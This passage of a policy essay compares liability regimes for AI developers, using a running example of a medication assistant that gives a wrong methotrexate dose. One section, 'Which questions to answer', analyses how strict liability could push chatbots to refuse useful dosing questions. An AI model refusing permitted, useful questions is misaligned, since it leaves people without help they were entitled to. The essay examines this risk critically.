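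The thresholds create a sharp jump in what a developer owes. Suppose a developer's models injure 499 people in a year, each of whom loses $80,000. The developer owes nothing under the Act, but with one more such injury it may owe the 500 victims a total of $40 million. The injuries do not have to come from the same mistake, so a wrong dose, a bad repair instruction and a dangerous recipe could all count towards the total. A very popular chatbot might reach 500 injuries without causing anything most people would call a catastrophe. The victims would still have to find one another and prove that the developer's models had caused every injury they wanted to count.

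The ARCH Act would give the methotrexate patient nothing if she were the only person hurt. She might still argue that the developer is strictly liable to her, because the Act would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous under the state's judge-made common law and would preserve all common-law claims. The institute evidently does not intend that result, since its summary limits the rule to catastrophic harm. The developer could also answer that a wrong dose is not one of the risks that made the activity abnormally dangerous. A legislature could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence to the bill.

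Developers that publish their weights would be strictly liable for catastrophes only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and happened within five years of the release. The general rule contains neither limit. If courts treated this as a special rule for open models, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing its weights, although it would then lose control over how people used the model.

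The Act also does not require insurance, so it would do nothing about developers that cannot pay for the harm they cause. The company with $5 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm would have the same incentives as before. The Act does not cap liability either, which preserves the incentives of the richest developers.

A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers smaller harms but applies only if the model is defective. It would declare frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. To decide whether a model was defective, courts would consider how well people could monitor and stop it, what safeguards it had against misuse, and whether the developer had tested it in the high-risk fields where its use was foreseeable. Most of these factors concern the developer's conduct, so a trial could closely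 resemble a negligence trial.

The bill's most useful provision for victims would require developers to keep records of their testing, monitoring and incidents for at least six years after a model's release, and would let a court assume that any records a developer could not produce would have helped the victim. The developer would also have to prove any claim that someone else's alterations had caused the harm, and ordinary fine-tuning would not count as an alteration. In the case of the university that retrained a model badly, the original developer would therefore find it harder to defend itself than under current law.

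### Bills that would protect developers

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect developers whose systems are used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A developer would be immune from claims over errors in that work if it published technical information about its model and clearly documented the model's limits for those professionals. The bill would override state claims against an immune developer, except for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside the professional use of the system.

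The case for such a bargain is that companies afraid of being sued will hide what they know. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report on policies for AI agents from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes immunity as a "carrot" that could encourage companies to accept outside audits and disclose how they work. This argument has some merit, because plaintiffs cite internal warnings against OpenAI, and a company would be safer never writing such warnings down. But disclosure helps a patient only if the doctor can use it to catch the mistake. If a competent doctor would miss the error, the doctor is not negligent, the developer is immune, and the patient bears the loss.

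Other proposals would protect developers when third parties misuse their models. The Fulcrum describes a federal framework that would do this, and under which Congress would avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. The framework would also set one national standard, while letting states enforce laws that protect children, consumers and public safety. Its rule on misuse is sensible in the case of the thief who learned to program from a chatbot. But without an exception for carelessness, the rule would also protect a developer that ignored its own alerts while a user planned a crime.

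Congress could also block state liability laws without deciding what should replace them. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican representative Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

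If a state passed the ARCH Act, such a law might suspend it, because the Act imposes liability for developing and releasing models. Audits and safety plans could do more than lawsuits to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, but they would not compensate anyone who was injured.

### One patient under eight rules

If the model itself made up the daily schedule for methotrexate and the patient sued its developer for damages, she would have to show under all of these rules that the answer caused her injury.

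| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Could she recover from the developer? | What else would she have to show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December | Yes, as the maker of a component | A defect in the model, which the court may presume |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Yes | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect |
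| New Jersey A5607 | In committee in mid-November | Probably, if the developer counts as a chatbot provider | Perhaps nothing, unless courts require a defect |
| Rhode Island S0358 | Did not pass in 2025 | No, because she was the user | – |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in autumn 2026 | No, because nobody was hacked | – |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model bill | Yes, if the model is powerful enough to be covered | A defect, with missing records counting against the developer |
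| ARCH Act | Model bill | No, unless the developer's models injured at least 499 others that year | No fault or defect |
| RISE Act | Proposed in 2025 | It would not block her claim, because she asked the assistant herself | Whatever state law requires |

In Europe, the developer's best argument would be that its model was only a component. The developer could say that people are entitled to expect less from a general-purpose model than from a medication assistant, and that the software firm made the product unsafe by selling it for medical use. The patient would then seek compensation from the software firm, as the assistant's manufacturer, or from the pharmacy chain if it had put its own brand on the assistant.

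The software firm would be an obvious defendant under the AI LEAD Act too, because anyone who designs or codes an AI application counts as a developer. If the wrong schedule had come from the firm's database, she could sue the firm without suing the model's developer. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act would help her less then, since it makes companies pay only when the frontier model itself is defective.

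The result would depend heavily on who asked the question. If she had asked on behalf of her father and he had taken the tablets, Rhode Island's bill could cover him as a bystander, provided a careful human adviser would not have made the mistake. New Jersey's bill might not cover him, because it protects users and he did not use the model. If a pharmacist had asked the model and passed on its answer, the RISE Act could make the developer immune, and the patient would have to prove that the pharmacist should have noticed the error.

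## What would strict liability change in a developer's decisions?

Strict liability would probably not stop a developer from releasing a popular model that occasionally gives someone the wrong dose. It could have much more effect on how the model answers medical questions and how hard the developer looks for its mistakes.

### Twenty cents a question

Suppose the medication assistant answers 2 million dosing questions a year, and one wrong answer a year causes a patient $400,000 of harm. If the model's developer has to pay for that injury, each question costs it an average of 20 cents, which is a serious problem if it charges the software firm one cent a question.

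Suppose the same 2 million questions reach the developer's own general chatbot, where one conversation in 1,000 concerns a dose. The $400,000 is then spread over 2 billion conversations, which comes to $0.0002 each. Someone who used the chatbot 1,000 times a year could cover their share with an extra 20 cents.

The developer could also improve the answers. Checking each one against a table of standard doses would cost $100,000 a year and prevent $240,000 of harm. Retraining the model to ask about a patient's other medicines would cost $50,000 a year and prevent another $80,000, but no rival does this and a patient's lawyer probably wouldn't think of it.

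| Yearly amounts | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on improvements | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Damages the developer pays | $0 | $80,000 |
| Developer's total cost | $100,000 (5 cents a question) | $230,000 (11.5 cents a question) |
| Harm that patients bear | $160,000 | $0 |
| Cost to everyone together | $260,000 | $230,000 |

Both rules lead the developer to buy the table, because a court would expect it. Only strict liability makes the retraining worth paying for.

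Products liability could produce either result. If the patient has to propose a reasonable alternative design, she will probably identify the table but not the retraining. Unlike a plaintiff in negligence, she has to show only that the product was unreasonable, not that anyone at the company acted carelessly, as Weil explains in *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. And if a court decided that people are entitled to expect correct doses, the developer would face much the same costs as under strict liability.

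### Whether and when to release the model

Injuries like this would cost a fraction of a cent per conversation, which would not keep a general chatbot off the market. Even if all injuries from the chatbot together cost fifty times as much, the total would be $20 million a year, or one cent per conversation.

Strict liability is more likely to affect the release date. Ramakrishnan reports that Adam Raine's parents allege OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a week to launch a day before Google's Gemini. Suppose delaying a model for a month would cost its developer $3 million in profit, and testing during that month would prevent ten injuries of $400,000 each. A strictly liable developer would wait, because it would save $4 million in damages. A developer liable only for negligence would wait if it expected to lose at least eight of the ten cases.

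These calculations use the developer's own estimate of the danger, which may be far too low. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release models could be the ones that most underestimate the risks. If the developer in the example expected two injuries instead of ten, it would launch immediately under either rule. A clear standard of care could correct for this overconfidence, because the developer would have to run the expected tests whatever it thought of its model. Strict liability sets no such standard, so it works less well when developers misjudge their products.

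Developers also have to guess which rule will apply. Weil points out that judges must wait for a suitable case before they can announce a policy, and by then a developer may have released several more models. A statute would influence the developer's decisions sooner.

### Which questions to answer

The developer of a general chatbot can refuse questions about doses, but the developer of the medication assistant cannot, because its product exists to answer them. Refusing would save the chatbot's developer $230,000 a year in improvements and damages, but some users might leave. If each user brings in $20 of profit a year, refusing would lose the developer money once more than 11,500 users left. That is about 0.6 per cent of its users, if 2 billion conversations come from 2 million people at 1,000 each.

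A strictly liable developer is therefore more likely to refuse questions that few people ask, or that come mainly from users who pay nothing. It might also sort questions by risk, answering the ordinary ones and sending the riskier ones to a pharmacist. If, after the improvements, 5 per cent of the questions come from people with kidney disease or several prescriptions, and these account for 60 per cent of the remaining $80,000 of harm, each of them costs the developer an average of 48 cents in damages, compared with less than 2 cents for each of the others.

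That is sensible if a pharmacist is available, but someone who needs to know at midnight whether to take another tablet may have to guess. If the chatbot refused all 2 million questions and one person in 500,000 guessed wrong, with $400,000 of harm each time, the four injuries a year would cost $1.6 million, compared with $80,000 for the improved answers. The developer would still save money by refusing, because it would owe damages for bad answers but normally not for refusals.

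Negligence law also seldom makes anyone pay for withholding advice, but it lets a careful developer answer without paying for the mistakes that happen despite that care. The risk that systems will refuse too many requests is therefore a stronger objection to strict liability than its effect on decisions to release them. This objection is strongest for free services, because their users cannot offer to pay the extra 11.5 cents.

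Limiting strict liability to bystanders, as Rhode Island's bill would have done, would avoid most of this problem. The developer would have no new reason to refuse a patient's question about her own tablets, but it would have a reason to be more cautious if she asked about her father's, an odd but perhaps tolerable result.

Developers can also keep answering and add a disclaimer. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), OpenAI's October 2025 change to its rules on legal and medical advice was mostly in the wording, and ChatGPT would still draft a contract if asked. Some lawyers had celebrated the change because they took it to be a ban on legal advice. A disclaimer may help a developer answer a claim of negligence or inadequate warnings. It helps a strictly liable developer much less, because that developer has to pay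 if a patient follows the answer and is hurt.

### What to charge and what to insure

If the developer would charge one cent a question without these costs, it would need to charge 6 cents under negligence and 12.5 cents under strict liability. The pharmacy chain might still pay the higher price, because a two-minute call to a pharmacist who earns $60 an hour costs it $2.

A developer could charge more for medical uses than for drafting e-mails if it knew how customers used the model. If it charged everyone the same, the firms drafting e-mails would pay for injuries to patients. They might then move to a cheaper supplier, leaving the developer with the riskiest customers and a higher average cost.

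Whether to insure depends largely on a company's size. With an average of one injury a year, the developer would have no injuries in about 37 per cent of years and three or more in about 8 per cent. A large company could pay for a bad year from its revenue. A software firm that handled 200,000 questions a year and was liable for the answers would face roughly a one in ten chance of a $400,000 bill. It would therefore want insurance, if it could find a policy that did not exclude AI.

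Under strict liability, insurers would pay more claims, but they would no longer have to predict whether a jury would find the developer careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that a premium due now could influence a company more reliably than the possibility of a lawsuit years later.

### Who pays under the contract?

A developer could also try to pass its losses to the businesses that use its model by asking them for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's legal liability. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for businesses that build on its Claude models, Anthropic covers claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, but it does not promise to cover claims over injuries. The customer has to decide whether the output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it, and has to cover outsiders' claims related to prohibited uses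 or to "Inputs or other data" that it provides.

Under those terms, inputs include questions from the customer's own users. If the methotrexate patient sued a developer with similar terms, the developer might argue that her claim related to an input, because she had typed the question, and that the software firm should therefore reimburse the developer. But a court might read the clause more narrowly, for instance as covering only harm that the input itself caused.

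The software firm and the developer could recover very different amounts from each other. Anthropic's business terms, like OpenAI's, cap damages at twelve months' fees, even for strict product liability, but the cap does not apply to indemnities. The firm would pay $20,000 a year in fees if it were charged one cent for each of 2 million questions. If the firm paid the patient $400,000, it could recover at most $20,000 from the developer. If the developer paid her instead and the indemnity applied, the firm would owe the developer the full $400,000.

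OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also cover business customers against intellectual property claims over output, with exceptions. According to figures from the contract-rating company TermScout in Law Journal Newsletters (2025), 33 per cent of AI vendors offer this protection, compared with 58 per cent of online software vendors generally. IAPP's *Contracting around AI reading the fine print* adds that business customers may have to indemnify vendors for claims arising from the customers' use of generative AI.

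There is better evidence about the terms that ordinary users accept. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, studied the public terms of 86 products, which their team collected in early 2025:

| Term | Products, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| The user indemnifies the provider | 75 |
| The user gives up negligence claims | 73 |
| The provider's damages are capped or fixed | 72 |
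| Disputes go to arbitration | 47 |
| The user gives up the right to join a class action | 44 |

In 60 of the 75 products with an indemnity, merely using the service could trigger it. If the patient had asked a chatbot about her father's tablets, and he had taken the wrong dose and sued the provider, such a clause, read literally, might require her to reimburse the provider. Some courts would probably refuse to enforce it against her. Newman and Sawicki left out cloud services and several business products, so their count does not measure how often deployers accept similar terms.

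### What would a ban on indemnities do?

In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the U.S. Senate, Arnold (2023) recommended limiting developers' power to push liability onto smaller companies. Arnold argued that a few developers with very desirable models would have the leverage to make smaller companies accept it. Developers would still be free to indemnify their users.

A ban on these indemnities might have less effect than one would expect on who ultimately pays, because the developer would try to raise its price by the $0.20 a question it could no longer recover from the software firm. But the ban would change who gains from a safer model. With a full indemnity, the $50,000 retraining programme would save the software firm $80,000 and the developer nothing. Only the developer could carry it out, and it would do so only if it could persuade customers to pay more for the safer model. Without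 the indemnity, the developer would save the $80,000 itself. A small software firm would also avoid the risk of a single bill that could bankrupt it.

A complete ban on indemnities would go too far, because the software firm should pay if its own database contains a wrong dose. A better rule would ban indemnities for the model's mistakes and allow them for the customer's bad data or prohibited uses. The companies would still argue about which of them caused the error, but they could settle that after the patient has been paid.

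Legislators would also have to stop users from signing away their claims. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce Chrysler's small print in 1960, but Newman and Sawicki find that American courts now generally enforce terms that rule out negligence claims. Banning one kind of clause may achieve little if a company can rely on others. For example, a patient who kept her right to join a class action would gain little from it if the contract capped her damages at $50, as one product's terms did.

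Even an unenforceable clause can discourage someone who believes it. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most clauses that stop employees from joining competitors, yet employers kept using them and workers kept obeying them. Newman and Sawicki therefore suggest penalties for companies that use banned terms. A ban without penalties would mainly help people who consult a lawyer.

### Test records and the value of not knowing

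Under negligence, a developer can use its test records to prove that it took care, but a plaintiff can also use them to prove that the developer knew about a danger and released the model anyway, which may also justify punitive damages. Ignorance is not always a defence, since a developer that never tested a medical model on standard doses would look careless. A developer is most tempted to skip tests for dangers that no court would expect it to investigate.

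Suppose a developer suspects that its model confuses two drugs with similar names. A $50,000 test would confirm the problem, and a $100,000 repair would prevent $400,000 of harm. If no court would expect the test, a developer liable only for negligence saves $150,000 by not testing. A strictly liable developer would owe $400,000 if it did nothing, so it would save $250,000 by testing and repairing the model.

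But this assumes that the victims can prove what injured them. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of causation is even more damaging to a developer under strict liability, because the plaintiff needs little else to win. If only a quarter of the victims could prove causation without the developer's test results, doing nothing would cost the developer $100,000, and it would be cheaper not to test.

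Punitive damages give a strictly liable developer another reason to keep quiet. If the repair would cost $600,000, paying $400,000 in compensation instead could be reasonable, but a memo comparing the two figures might look callous to a jury. Ramakrishnan notes that evidence of wrongdoing can also lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish both kinds of award, but Ramakrishnan sees a serious drawback, because compensation for other losses alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

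Under Weil's plan to award punitive damages for near misses, a developer that carefully recorded each one would be compiling evidence for very large claims against itself. This could discourage developers from keeping such records, so the plan would work much better if they also had to report near misses.

Negligence has a different advantage, because it makes plaintiffs find out how a company made its decisions. The resulting publicity may hurt the company more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawyers' investigations have helped bring about car recalls. Under strict liability, lawyers would have less reason to investigate, although the chance of punitive damages would still encourage some to do so.

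### Required tests and protected reports

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest either requiring developers to investigate and document risks or treating such work as evidence of care. A requirement is stronger because developers could no longer gain by staying ignorant, and it would also protect careful companies from less careful rivals. Arnold recommends duties to test models, monitor them after release and report harm, partly because uncertainty about the present rules puts safer companies at a disadvantage. But documentation should not be conclusive proof of care, or a developer could record a serious danger, do nothing about it and still avoid liability.

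Ramakrishnan proposes that legislators consider extra damages for developers whose models injure someone and who failed to look for the harm, disclose it, or hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such evaluators could be personally liable. These penalties would apply only after a victim won a case, so they would do little about injuries that nobody traced to a model.

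The evaluators may not be very independent either. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the organisations that test models, and that these organisations need developers' permission to do so. A legal right of access would at least let evaluators criticise a developer without fear of being shut out.

Legislators could also require developers to promptly report dangerous answers and near misses to a safety agency, and bar plaintiffs from using the reports themselves as evidence. Plaintiffs would still need access to the underlying conversation logs and test results, because otherwise a developer could keep damaging evidence out of court by reporting it.

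Protecting incident reports would make it harder for victims to prove their case under negligence, because they need to show what the developer knew or should have known. Under strict liability, the patient mainly needs the log of what the assistant told her. The protection therefore fits better with strict liability, especially if a developer loses it by failing to report an incident.

### What pays under each rule?

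| Measure | Negligence | Products liability for design | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on standard doses before release | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Telling deployers about known weaknesses | Pays | Pays | Pays if they act on the information |
| Cheap precautions that courts would overlook | Seldom pays | Pays if the patient's expert could identify them | Pays |
| Delaying release to prevent more injuries | Pays if a court would call an earlier release careless | Pays if the delay would produce a better design that a court would expect | Pays if the damages saved exceed the lost profit |
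| Refusing useful but risky questions | Seldom pays | Seldom pays, unless courts treat every wrong dose as a defect | Pays if few customers would leave |

A developer that does not know which rule it will face can safely start with the obvious tests and the cheap repairs. It should also agree with each deployer on who will check the answers, and keep enough records to show which company introduced an error. Under strict liability, these records could help the patient prove that the error came from the model, but they could also show that the wrong dose came from the software firm's database.

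Strict liability and negligence differ most in how they affect research into failures that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Suppose a $5 million project has a one in four chance of finding a way to stop $30 million of injuries. A strictly liable developer would expect to save $7.5 million in damages, so the project is worthwhile if the solution is cheap to use. Under negligence, the developer usually owes nothing for those injuries while the problem remains unsolved, so solving it would save nothing. Success could raise its costs, because courts might then expect it to use the solution in every model it sells.
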